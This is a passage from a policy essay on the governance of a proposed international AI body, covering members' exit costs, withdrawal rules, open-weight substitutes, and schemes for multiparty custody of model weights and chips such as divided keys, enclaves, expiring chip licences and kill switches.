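A country that joins an AI body would probably close its own frontier project first, since sharing the cost of development is a main reason for joining. It could still reopen the project at that point, but its hospitals, tax offices and companies would then build their systems around the body's models. They would write instructions for those models, train staff to use them and test that the results were safe, and switching to another model would mean repeating much of this work. Meanwhile, the country's engineers would move to the body or into other jobs. After a few years, nobody at home might know how to train a large model with current methods.

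A country can take any of these steps without deciding to become dependent, and refusing them also has disadvantages. Abecassis and colleagues describe the choice for countries without frontier AI as one between dependency and weakness. A country that limits its use of foreign AI avoids dependency but may fall behind economically and militarily. Joint ownership gives members a say, but it doesn't remove the technical dependence. Li and Mueller (2026), in *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI*, warn that shared data centres can create new forms of lock-in, and advise countries to insist on workable exit options before they sign.

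Members of the US Congress fear that Chinese AI models, which companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash have adopted, will be similarly hard to replace. In a joint report from November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to provide about $5 billion to replace it. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the committees warn that removing Chinese models once they are widely used would also take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

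The warning rests on an analogy with replacing radio masts, but a company can switch its software to a different AI model much faster than it can replace a mast. The delay would come mainly from retesting whatever relied on the old model. However, a member leaving an AI body might have to switch and retest systems across its whole public sector at once, without being able to keep the old model until the new one was ready.

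The power to cut a member off makes this dependence dangerous. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain that networks for payments and communications tend to run through a few central hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). SWIFT, the Belgian company through which banks send each other payment messages, has been used for both. The United States obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist money after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under EU sanctions and American pressure.

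An AI body's data centres would be hubs of the kind Farrell and Newman describe, but their traffic would reveal more because ministries would send them drafts, medical records and military questions. Farrell and Newman wrote about states, but the body's leadership would run these hubs from day to day, so it could also watch members or threaten to cut them off. A host state could do the same. The American order of June 2026 cut off European users of Claude Mythos 5, as Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey note in *Access is Not Safety*.

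### A formula for the exit cost

The exit cost is what a member loses, and it can be estimated as follows:

exit cost = (service lost per month × months needed to replace it) + cost of rebuilding − value of the substitute

The substitute is whatever other AI the member can use until its own replacement is ready, and the substitute's value is counted over the same months.

Suppose a mid-sized member gains $5 billion a month from the body's AI and wants to leave and build its own. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion. Abecassis and colleagues projected in 2025 that a leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026, so rebuilding would cost about $39 billion. The fastest plan for a data centre of this size is to build it in 12 months. If the member had no substitute during that time, it would lose $60 billion in services, and leaving would cost about $99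 billion in total.

Valuing a substitute requires an assumption about how quickly AI becomes less useful as it falls behind the frontier. The assumption in the table is that it loses half its usefulness for every 12 months of lag.

| Substitute | Usefulness compared with the body's AI | Value over 12 months | Exit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $0 | $99 billion |
| 24 months behind | 25% | $15 billion | $84 billion |
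| 7 months behind | 67% | $40 billion | $59 billion |
| 3 months behind | 84% | $50 billion | $49 billion |

Nobody has measured this rate of decline, and it surely differs between a school and a cyber-defence agency. If usefulness halved every six months instead, the exit cost would be $57 billion with a substitute three months behind, $72 billion at seven months, and $95 billion at 24 months.

A good substitute may also make it unnecessary for a member to rebuild its own AI project. A member that relied permanently on AI three months behind the frontier would lose about $10 billion a year. At that rate, a $39 billion project of its own would take about four years to pay off, not counting running costs, so the member might do without one. If the AI were 24 months behind, the member would lose $45 billion a year and would have to rebuild quickly.

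Two of the assumptions are optimistic for the member. It needs chips to run any substitute, and if it had none, even the fastest construction on record would take about four months. With a substitute three months behind, that delay would raise its exit cost from $49 billion to about $65 billion. Replacing the service could also take far longer than 12 months. Li and Mueller cite a reported wait of eight to ten years for a grid connection in Britain, although the government has introduced zones where data centres get faster planning approval. Over eight years, the lost service alone would cost $480 billion without a substitute, compared with $76 billion if the member could always use AI three months behind.

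Leaving would be much harder for some members than for others. If the United States left the body in Forethought's draft treaty, it could take over the data centres on its own soil within days, and probably the contractor too, unless the other members held part of the model weights. Canada or the Netherlands would have to start almost from nothing. An American threat to leave would therefore be believable, unlike a Dutch one, and this would give the United States influence beyond its 52 percent of the votes.

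### How far behind the substitutes are

The most likely substitutes are open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares their scores on a combined index of benchmarks with those of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag has grown by a day every day since.

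Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI calculated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October for skill in cyberattacks and cyber defence. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a lag of four to seven months in its own cyber tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It also found the open models much cheaper to run.

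The measured lag depends on the test. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a historical range of six to 18 months. Three months is therefore an optimistic figure for a country choosing a substitute today, and seven is a reasonable one for demanding work. All these comparisons also leave out unreleased closed models. An AI body would have such models too, and a departing member would be further behind those.

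The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so a member that left the body might come to depend on Chinese developers instead. The House Homeland Security Committee considers open release a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. A developer cannot withdraw or change a model that a country has already downloaded, but it can stop publishing new ones. Abecassis and colleagues expect national security agencies to press for this once open models become dangerous enough.

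### What a ban on outside training would do

Forethought's draft treaty would limit members' own training to 10²⁷ calculations, which is high enough to allow today's substitutes for the international body's AI. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model of January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, about 1/170 of that limit.

But the treaty lets the body change the threshold as AI improves, and doesn't list this among the major decisions that need a two-thirds majority. The United States could therefore presumably lower it alone. A threshold 200 times lower would have covered Kimi K2.5. The treaty would also exclude countries outside the body from AI-related trade if they exceeded the same threshold, which would put pressure on China's developers too. It doesn't specify whether downloading a free model counts as trade.

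If such a ban worked, the substitutes would stop improving while the body's models continued to advance. A substitute three months behind would be 24 months behind after 21 months. If the body's AI improved twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the same gap would open in less than a year. In the worked example, the member's exit cost would rise from $49 billion to $84 billion even though the member had changed nothing.

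The member would also lose other means of leaving. The draft treaty makes the right to buy frontier chips a benefit of membership, and a country that left and then trained a large model without permission would be cut off from AI-related trade. The treaty also has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave such a treaty only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal, the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, or all the parties agree to let it go. Otherwise, a dissatisfied member might have to wait for the permanent arrangements meant to replace the treaty, which could come as late as 2045.

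There are strong reasons for the ban. Forethought wants the body to have at least a short monopoly so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it, and a member free to leave and compete with it would undermine that. But the note also lists threats other countries could use to bring the United States into the project, including building a rival AGI programme and withholding chipmaking equipment. Countries that signed the treaty would give up the first threat and perhaps weaken the second. Members should therefore settle the terms of exit before they sign, while they still have alternatives.

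### Europe's replacement for GPS

The Galileo satellite system shows how long it can take to build a replacement, even for rich governments that have agreed to pay for it. In the 1990s Europe relied on GPS, which the American military runs. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. The European Commission proposed a European system in 1999, and governments approved its development in 2002, with service planned for 2008. The plan to share the cost with private companies collapsed in 2007, so the EU paid for the satellites itself. Galileo's first services started in December 2016, about 17 years after the proposal. By then it had cost roughly €10 billion, around three times the early estimates.

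Europe could wait because GPS kept working and was free, so in effect it did not fall behind. A member leaving an AI body could not count on similar access, and a 17-year wait would be extremely long in AI. But a government can copy software and rent chips, and it doesn't have to launch anything into orbit.

When Britain left the EU, it lost access to Galileo's encrypted service for governments, after contributing about £1.2 billion to the programme. It considered building its own system for an estimated £3 billion to £5 billion but abandoned the plan in 2020. British phones still receive Galileo's open signal as well as GPS, so the country could bear the loss. Members of an AI body may likewise get nothing from their contributions after they leave, unless the charter gives them a right to something they can take with them.

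### How often states leave

States seldom leave international organizations. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) counted 387 withdrawals across 534 organizations between 1914 and 2022, an average of less than one per organization in more than a century. About 90 percent of threats to withdraw did not lead to withdrawal, and about half of the states that did leave later returned.

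Some researchers conclude that states mostly use withdrawal to bargain. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail. It won lower costs and cancelled its withdrawal before the waiting period ended. States are more likely to leave when their preferences differ from those of other members, and when their power is declining and they expect to have less to bargain with later. An AI body's smaller members would be in a similar position if they stood to lose more by leaving each year. They would have reason to make their threats early, possibly before they knew whether the body was working.

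The United States announced in January 2026 that it would leave 66 international bodies, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that only a handful of these are among the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organizations it belongs to. It is staying in the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and the World Bank, where it has the most votes. It would probably also stay in an AI body where it had 52 percent of the votes, unless the other members began to block its major decisions.

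An organization usually survives a withdrawal, but it is more likely to collapse when founding members leave. One departure seldom leads to others unless the first state to leave is powerful. Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, and eight more countries followed within five years. An AI body would therefore have reason to take a large founder's threat to leave seriously.

These figures are weaker evidence about whether an AI body's members could leave, because most organizations in the data do not supply something that members need every day. A country that left UNESCO lost influence and some goodwill, but its hospitals continued to work. States stayed in such bodies even though leaving would have done them fairly little harm, whereas they might stay in an AI body because leaving would do them more harm than they could bear. An outside observer would see few withdrawals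 in either case.

### How much notice a member should give

Most international organizations make a departing member wait six months to a year. The most detailed proposal for AI, Finke's July 2026 paper, recommends four months. The paper concerns a different arrangement, in which NATO members and China limit the computation they use for training but continue to run their own AI. The agreement would last five years, while a new organization worked out the conditions for safely relaxing the limit. If members could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Before the five years were up, a member could leave because of extraordinary events.

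Finke bases the notice period for withdrawal on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. Members would need to be free of the limit before that country overtook them. Since construction could take as little as four months, the notice should be no longer than that. Four months would be short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that an earlier study examined. The Paris Agreement on climate change requires a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two.

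A condition on withdrawal such as "extraordinary events" restrains members only a little. Finke rates it low for verifiability and notes that states may dispute whether a withdrawal is valid, as they still dispute North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

That last point does not carry over to a joint AI body. Its members would need a right to leave mainly as protection against its leadership or its strongest member, whether or not any outsider was catching up. The right matters most to small states under weighted voting, since others can outvote them. Unlike the countries in Finke's scenario, a departing member would also need time to replace a service. In the worked example, twelve months of continued service would prevent a gap, while four months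 would leave an eight-month gap and cost the member $40 billion if it had no substitute.

The charter could set separate periods for the two purposes. A departing member could begin building at once, be free of the training limit after four months, and receive the body's services for twelve. But it could then race against the body for eight months while using the body's AI. Making both periods twelve months would avoid this, but it would also hold the member back while an outside rival caught up. The better choice depends on whether such a rival exists, so the charter could keep the training limit for the full year unless independent inspectors confirmed that an outsider was building.

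### Exit rules for a charter

Every measure that makes it easier to leave also helps members who want to leave for bad reasons, such as starting a military AI project. It could also encourage members to leave, as Hirschman's railway customers did, when they should stay and argue. The measures therefore have to give a departing member enough AI to meet its needs, but not enough to compete at the frontier.

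The body could place copies of its older models in escrow with an independent custodian, who would release them when agreed conditions were met. In the worked example, a year-old model would keep half its usefulness, so it would lower the exit cost from $99 billion to $69 billion. The deposit would need to include the software and instructions for running the model, and members should test it every year on their own machines. Late deposits, or a copy that failed to run, would be signs that the arrangement was not working in practice.

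Releasing a model from escrow is dangerous because its weights cannot be recalled. As AISI explains, whoever has a copy can remove its safeguards, pass it on and run it where nobody can monitor it. In late 2026 a year-old model would add little to this risk, because anyone could already download something about as capable. But if a training ban worked, the escrowed model might be the most capable one outside the body, and the escrow would then be most dangerous when members most needed it. To limit the risk, members could choose older models or require the country that receives one to run it only in data centres open to inspection.

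Portable data would let members switch faster. Members could have a right to take their records, instructions, test results and training examples with them in a standard format, and the body could let customers connect through the same interface that other AI suppliers use. In the worked example, each month saved would be worth up to $5 billion. This is probably the least expensive of the measures, but it also carries safety risks. Developers can train a new model on the answers of a better one, and the House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models in ways like this. The right should therefore cover what the member put in and the results it needs to keep its services running, but not a bulk archive of the model's answers. Any export would also create another copy of sensitive records that thieves could steal.

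Each member could keep its own chips and a team able to run and adapt models below the training limit. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, argues that adapting open models to a country's languages, laws and health system gives most of the development benefit at a fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. He cites Apertus, a model from two Swiss universities with open weights and data, as proof that a small state can produce such a model. A member could also run a tenth of its public services on this national substitute all year to make sure that the systems work. In the worked example, the lower quality of a substitute seven months behind would cost about $2 billion a year, plus the price of the chips.

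Small members could share this capability. Training spread over data centres in several countries has become more practical since 2023, although Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey note that nobody has demonstrated the newer techniques at the scale of the largest models. If four members left together and split the cost of rebuilding equally, each would pay about $10 billion instead of $39 billion. But their chips and engineers would give them a head start in a race, so inspectors would have to check that they stayed below the limit while they were members. In peacetime, a more likely failure is that finance ministries would see the spare capacity as waste and cut it. The first sign would be a team that had not run a full test for a year or two.

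Finally, the charter could guarantee service throughout the notice period, so that the leadership could not punish a member for announcing its departure. The member would continue to pay, and the body would have to supply the same models at the same speed and price as before. The danger is that the body might have to keep serving a government that was using its AI to attack others. The charter needs an exception for such cases, but the leadership should not decide when it applies. A panel of judges could decide within days and suspend only the dangerous uses, leaving hospitals and tax offices connected. The guarantee would also need the consent of the states that host the data centres, because any of them could end the service with an export order, whatever the charter said.

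## Dividing custody of model weights and computing power

A member that leaves an AI body takes away its money and its vote, but the leadership keeps the models and the chips. Instead of leaving, members could protect themselves by ensuring that the body cannot run its AI unless enough of them agree. Some bank vaults similarly open only when two employees turn their keys. This is called threshold custody, in which any k of n holders must act together to unlock something. Under Forethought's proposal, six of the nine founding members would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model weights.

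A lock like this would give members something to withhold even from a body with its own income, AI staff and power plants. But weights can be in storage, in training or in daily use, and most available locks cover only some of these.

### Dividing a key

Forethought qualifies its plan with the words "if technically feasible". For weights in storage, the plan is already feasible. *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the same note, suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a cryptographic method that Adi Shamir published in 1979.

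The method works because two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three governments should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It then gives each government one point on the line.

| Government | x | Share (y) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 13 |
| C | 3 | 16 |

If A and C compare their shares, they see that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step. One step before A's point, at x = 0, the line's height must be 10 − 3 = 7, which is the secret. A cannot work this out alone, because a line through its point could start at any height. Real systems replace ordinary arithmetic with remainders from division by a large prime number, so that a share does not reveal even the rough size of the secret. For a six-of-nine rule, the computer draws a curve with five random coefficients,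 so it takes at least six points to determine the curve.

The founders would divide a short key rather than the weights. The body would encrypt the weights with the key and could store the encrypted file anywhere. A thief would need the file and six shares of the key. If the thief had a 10 percent chance of stealing each share, and the thefts were independent, the chance of getting at least six would be about one in 16,000.

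However, the computer that generates the key holds the whole key, and anyone who has tampered with that computer can copy it. Cryptographic methods exist that let the holders create a key jointly, so that the whole key is never in one place, and a charter should require one of them. The body's engineers would also have had access to the unencrypted weights, and they could not prove that they had kept no other copy.

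### From storage to use

Ordinary chips cannot compute with encrypted weights, so the body has to decrypt a model to run it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts and leaders in industry and government, identifies this as a window of vulnerability. For a busy model, this window would stay open, because customers would use the model day and night on thousands of machines. Six governments could not approve every question, so they would unlock the model once, and readable weights would then remain in the memory of the body's chips. If the governments later changed their minds, their shares would no longer give them control over the model.

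This undermines the six-of-nine rule in the case Forethought proposed it for, where the United States takes full control of the data centres after the project has created AGI. If the model were running at the time, American officials would find the weights already decrypted. The divided key would help only if the machines lost power or wiped their memories before anyone copied the weights. It would be no more useful against a dismissed director whose staff were running the model every day.

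Someone who copied the weights would not need a huge data centre to run them. To show that a country with the weights still needs hardware, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends running it on groups of 64 or more AI chips. But a rebellious insider could easily find 64 chips, which are roughly 0.004 percent of the 1.6 million in the earlier example of a body with five host countries. A closed frontier model might need more, but probably still a tiny fraction of the body's chips.

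A further problem is that the body could train its next model on unlocked machines. The weights would then be readable from the first day, and the leadership would never have to encrypt them. Within a year or so, the founders could hold shares of a key to a model that hardly anyone used. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a remedy called model locking, in which the chips encrypt the weights during training and a central or multilateral body decides who gets the decryption keys. To cover every later model, all the chips that the international body used for training would need this feature.

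Even then, the model would be useless unless its answers left the locked chips, and developers could train another model on those answers. Members would therefore also have to make sure that the leadership had no large stock of unlocked chips elsewhere.

### Splitting the model itself

Another approach is to spread a running model over several sites so that none of them has all of it. A model consists of layers, each of which does some arithmetic and passes the results to the next. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an internationally monitored data centre could run one small but crucial part, such as a single layer, while a country ran the rest wherever it liked. If the monitored site stopped returning results, the model would stop too. Unlike a divided key, this gives members control over the model's daily use.

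The other sites see what goes into the missing layer and what comes out, so with enough examples their engineers could train a replacement. An insider might also collect the pieces one by one. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) addresses this second danger by regularly changing the pieces in ways that cancel out. In a toy version, one site multiplies by 6 and the next by 5, so together they multiply by 30. The system then doubles the first number and halves the second, giving 12 and 2.5, which still multiply to 30. But an insider who took the 6 before the change and the 2.5 after it would have a model that multiplies by 15.

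This protection works only if running the whole system takes much more computing power than any attacker has. That is a reasonable assumption for a model spread over many small participants, but not under the draft treaty, which would put half the computing power in one country.

Splitting a model also conflicts with other security advice. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which aims to protect models against the most capable state attackers, would keep each group of machines with access to the weights in a single facility, with no direct network link to any other group. Large transfers would travel on encrypted disks. A model divided between, say, Canada and Japan could not meet this standard, because its halves would have to exchange data constantly. Members would have to decide whether they feared outside thieves more than they feared each other and the leadership.

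Secure computation would go further, because the holders would calculate with their shares and never combine them. Suppose two sites multiply a secret weight, 5, by a customer's input, 4. One site holds 2 and the other holds 3, which sum to 5. They multiply their shares by 4 to get 8 and 12, and the customer adds these to get 20, without either site learning the weight. Other steps, such as finding the larger of two hidden numbers, require the sites to exchange many messages, and a large model contains an enormous number of such steps.

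The delay makes the method impractical for frontier AI. In 2023, a system called PUMA needed about five minutes to produce one token, or roughly one word, with a model of 7 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. A 300-word answer would have taken more than a day. Even a hundredfold improvement would leave customers waiting about three seconds for each word. IFP's *Faster AI diffusion through hardware based verification* calls zero-knowledge proofs, a related technique for proving a claim without revealing the data behind it, "egregiously expensive" for AI.

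### Protected enclaves

A cheaper solution is to decrypt the weights only inside an enclave, a part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot access. An enclave can issue an attestation, a signed report of which program it is running. The founders could release their shares of the key only to enclaves running the approved model with the approved software. The body's staff could then operate the model but not read its weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that developers could encrypt a model so that only particular chips could decrypt it, which would also let members know where it was running.

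In one small demonstration, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023), the institute and the start-up Mithril Security showed how a model's owner could lend it to an untrusted borrower, measure its use and keep the ability to switch it off. The demonstration used Intel's general-purpose processors and was too slow and insecure to deploy as it stood.

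In a later trial, the non-profit OpenMined placed the British government's confidential biology questions in the same enclave as a model from Anthropic, a frontier developer. This let the government test the model without either side seeing the other's secrets. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) concludes that a government and a company can share control over an evaluation. Sharing control of a product with millions of users would be much harder.

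Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working to bring enclaves into everyday use. Most of this work is on running models rather than training them, and chipmakers have no common standard for attestation. Ansari (2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and reports that the enclaves in Nvidia's H100 generation cannot protect a job that runs on several chips, although Nvidia has announced wider support. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into SGX, Intel's older enclave system.

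Even an unbreakable enclave enforces only the rules in its software. If the director's staff could approve a new version of that software, the enclave would protect the director's version just as securely as it had protected the members' version.

### Licences that expire

Under any of these arrangements, members could give permission once and then be unable to withdraw it. An operating licence that expires would solve this problem. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor through which all data must pass. This "guarantee processor" could let the chip work only with a valid licence. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys and could destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

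The licence could require signatures from every government in a group, or from a majority of them. Petrie and colleagues point out that letting its licence expire is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely. The chip's owner can block a shutdown message, but cannot forge the signatures the chip needs to keep running.

These devices could control both training and daily use. They could also prevent any model above a certain size from being released in a form that unlocked chips could read. Every successor would then be locked from the start, as long as all training took place on locked chips.

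How quickly members can stop a forbidden training run depends on the length of the licence. In the earlier example of a dismissed director, members took two months to notice the problem and agree on a response, and the run needed four. If they renewed the licence the day before they agreed to refuse, the run would continue for one more licence period, so they would need licences of less than two months to be sure of stopping it in time. Shorter licences would stop faster runs, but governments would have to sign more often, which would increase the risk of a late signature accidentally shutting everything down.

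### Who signs, and who can refuse

The most detailed study of the signing rules is Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). They consider a worldwide agreement between major powers, in which the software on chips would enforce a common set of rules. An AI body would be smaller, but its members would face much the same choices.

In the basic version, every member of a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, has to sign each change to the rules. Small states could share a signature. Since each approver has a veto, no government can use the rules to pursue a private political aim. But the rules can never be stricter than the least cautious approver wants, and a larger group will take longer to agree.

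Each update expires after a set time, such as three months, so that nobody can keep using old rules. An approver could therefore blackmail the others by threatening not to sign the next update, since everyone's chips would shut down without it. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the current rules while negotiations continued.

Governments could also abuse extensions. If one signature were enough, a government could publicly sign a stricter set of rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If two of three approvers had to sign, two could band together and threaten the third. One remedy is to keep each government's signing key inside a tamper-proof processor that will not sign two conflicting updates.

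The alternative is to let any k of n members change the rules. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes to block changes by themselves, because a majority could otherwise slow down the type of chip that one state relied on. But they note that some states might want a majority to have power over any single member, so that no member could dominate the rest.

Aarne and Petrie also describe a fallback set of rules, under which a chip whose licence had expired could still do small jobs or run models that the approvers had already accepted as safe. This could make refusing a licence much easier for an AI body's members to bear, because they could stop a training run while their hospitals went on using last year's model. However, the body's leadership would also keep the income from that model. Aarne and Petrie warn that a fallback would be hard to build and that nobody could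 reliably correct mistakes in it later.

### Kill switches

Forethought proposes kill switches in its note, though not in the treaty text. These would be a cruder tool, and the note does not specify how they would work. A switch might send a shutdown signal, which the body's staff could block, or cut the electricity, which would require on-site equipment outside the staff's control.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed AI agreements. Four include kill switches, three include licences of the kind described above, and seven include on-site inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a complete shutdown to remain reliable even where other checks fail, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. The choice of operator is therefore crucial for an AI body.

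In a footnote, Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept the switches and offers a milder version. Each founder would own a fixed share of the chips and could destroy only its own. The more the United States owned, the less this would restrain it. If it owned half, the other eight founders could at most double the time a training run took. The chips are also expensive, so governments might hesitate to destroy them even when they had good reason to.

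A kill switch also has no effect on a copy of the weights that has already left the building.

### The arithmetic of six out of nine

A rule that requires many signatures makes the body hard to run, because a few refusals can stop it. If six of nine founders must sign to renew a licence, any four can stop the AI by refusing.

The table shows the results of different rules for nine founders. It assumes that the founders decide independently and that each has a 10 percent chance of being unavailable when its signature is due, a 5 percent chance of refusing for a bad reason, and a 50 percent chance of refusing when the leadership has rebelled. The last three columns leave out founders who are unavailable.

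| Signatures needed | Chance that enough founders are available | Refusals that stop the AI | Chance of a stop for bad reasons | Chance of a stop when the leadership rebels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 38.7% | 1 | 37% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 77.5% | 2 | 7.1% | 98.0% |
| 7 | 94.7% | 3 | 0.8% | 91.0% |
| 6 | 99.2% | 4 | 0.06% | 74.6% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 5 | 0.003% | 50.0% |

If all nine had to sign, the body could rarely work. A kill switch that any one founder could use alone would have the same 37 percent chance of being used for bad reasons. The six-of-nine rule almost never stops the AI wrongly, but it fails to stop the AI about a quarter of the time when the leadership rebels. On these invented figures, seven signatures might be a better rule for renewing licences. With a single deadline, the body would fail to get seven signatures about 5 percent of the time, but members could reduce this risk by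 collecting signatures over several weeks.

All these figures are too optimistic because they assume that the founders act independently. Five of the founders share intelligence, so they would probably receive the same warnings, and four of them might be reluctant to oppose Washington. If these five always acted together and had a 10 percent chance of being unavailable as a group, the chance of getting six signatures would drop from 99.2 percent to 90 percent, because the other four founders could not supply six on their own. If those four, the chipmaking countries, also acted as one, the chance would drop to 81 percent.

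Bloc voting would also weaken the protection against the United States. The custody rule gives each of the nine founders one vote on decryption, whatever its share of the equity, and requires six votes. If the United States and its four intelligence partners voted together, they would need only one more vote, perhaps from the Netherlands or Japan, so decryption would require two separate consents instead of six. Aarne and Petrie considered splitting a state's votes among several independent representatives, but they expect governments to make their representatives vote together. A more promising rule would require at least two of the six signatures to come from outside the intelligence partnership, although the partners could still block any decryption.

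Technical failures can be linked too. If all nine founders kept their shares in the same model of security device, one flaw could expose every share at once.

### How far the technology has got

In his April 2026 review, Ansari rated each mechanism on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research, or speculative. He gave the lowest rating, speculative, to multiparty control of training, in which a run cannot begin until several governments have signed. He found no prototype, and nobody had settled how to manage the keys, what to do if a signatory failed to answer, or who should choose the signatories.

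| Lock | What it covers | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Divided key | Stored weights | Available now |
| Model split between sites | Daily use, possibly training | Experimental |
| Secure computation | Stored weights and daily use | Far too slow for frontier models |
| Enclaves | Daily use | In commercial use, but Ansari thinks they need research before governments can rely on them |
| Expiring licences in chips | Training and daily use | Requires research, according to Ansari |
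| Off-switches in chips | Training and daily use | Requires research, according to Ansari |
| Signatures from several governments before training | The start of a training run | Speculative, according to Ansari |

Intel has already sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Ansari describes a similar scheme in which an AI chip would drop to 1 percent of its normal speed when its licence expired. One design would scatter 10,000 security blocks over a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up only about half a percent of the transistors on an Nvidia H100. The difficulty is making the lock withstand an owner who has plenty of time to work on the chip in a laboratory.

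Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely. If work had begun in December 2026, the mechanisms would be widespread by some point between 2032 and 2034. An AI body could shorten the second stage by filling its new data centres only with locked chips, but it would have to open without them.

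*Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* described the closest thing to a prototype in March 2026, shortly before Ansari's review. Two participants each had to approve an agreement before a model would run under it. An operator entered six-digit codes from two administrators' devices, and the software then allowed the model to read handwritten digits. The test shows that the procedure can work in software, but it did not use locks in the chips or train a large model.

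*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) reviewed 20 ways to control AI in daily use. Companies already had the basic technology for 15 of them, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself. The leaders of an international AI body would be in a similar position, with skilled engineers and complete control of the machines. The review also found that fine-tuning could remove safeguards built into the model, whereas controls on the platform around it could survive. This is another reason to tie the members' permission to the chips rather than rely on the model's good behaviour.

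### A working precedent in the internet's address book

The global Domain Name System, which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use, has used threshold custody since 2010. Operators sign their entries with cryptographic keys to stop criminals from sending users to false addresses, and one root key authenticates the keys below it. ICANN, a non-profit organization in California, keeps copies of the root key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in Virginia and California.

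Four times a year, staff and volunteers from several countries meet at one of the sites for a key ceremony. Each site has seven volunteers, and at least three must attend with keys to the boxes that hold the device's smart cards. The device then signs the keys the system will use for the next quarter. Another seven volunteers hold the means to recover a backup, which would take five of them. ICANN broadcasts the ceremony and publishes its records.

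ICANN's key ceremonies resemble an expiring licence more than a divided key to the weights. The root key never leaves its device, and the signatures it produces expire. If the ceremonies stopped for long enough, many computers would start to reject addresses they could no longer verify. Members of an AI body could guard the keys that sign their licences in the same way. But ICANN's volunteers have little reason to quarrel over signing a few small files each quarter. Governments would have more, because they would be deciding whether to stop some of the most valuable machines in the world.

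The ceremony has also had trouble with much less at stake. In February 2020 the lock on a safe failed, and ICANN had to postpone the ceremony by several days. Two months later, the pandemic kept volunteers from travelling. Several sent their keys to ICANN's staff, who opened the boxes for them while others watched by video, and the device produced enough signatures for nine months instead of three.

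That was a sensible response to an emergency, but it gave the volunteers' keys to the organization the volunteers were meant to check, and it tripled how long the permission lasted. The head of an AI body would have good reason to suggest the same thing in a crisis. A charter could forbid members from giving their shares or signing keys to the body's staff, and each government could keep a spare signing site on its own territory. If members began letting the body hold their keys "for convenience", they would lose their check on it in practice.

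### Who builds and checks the locks

An AI body would probably have better engineers than most of its members, as well as an AI that can find flaws in software. If those engineers built the locks on the weights and computing power, they could leave themselves a way in. Members would struggle to tell whether they had, because a deliberate weakness can look like an ordinary mistake.

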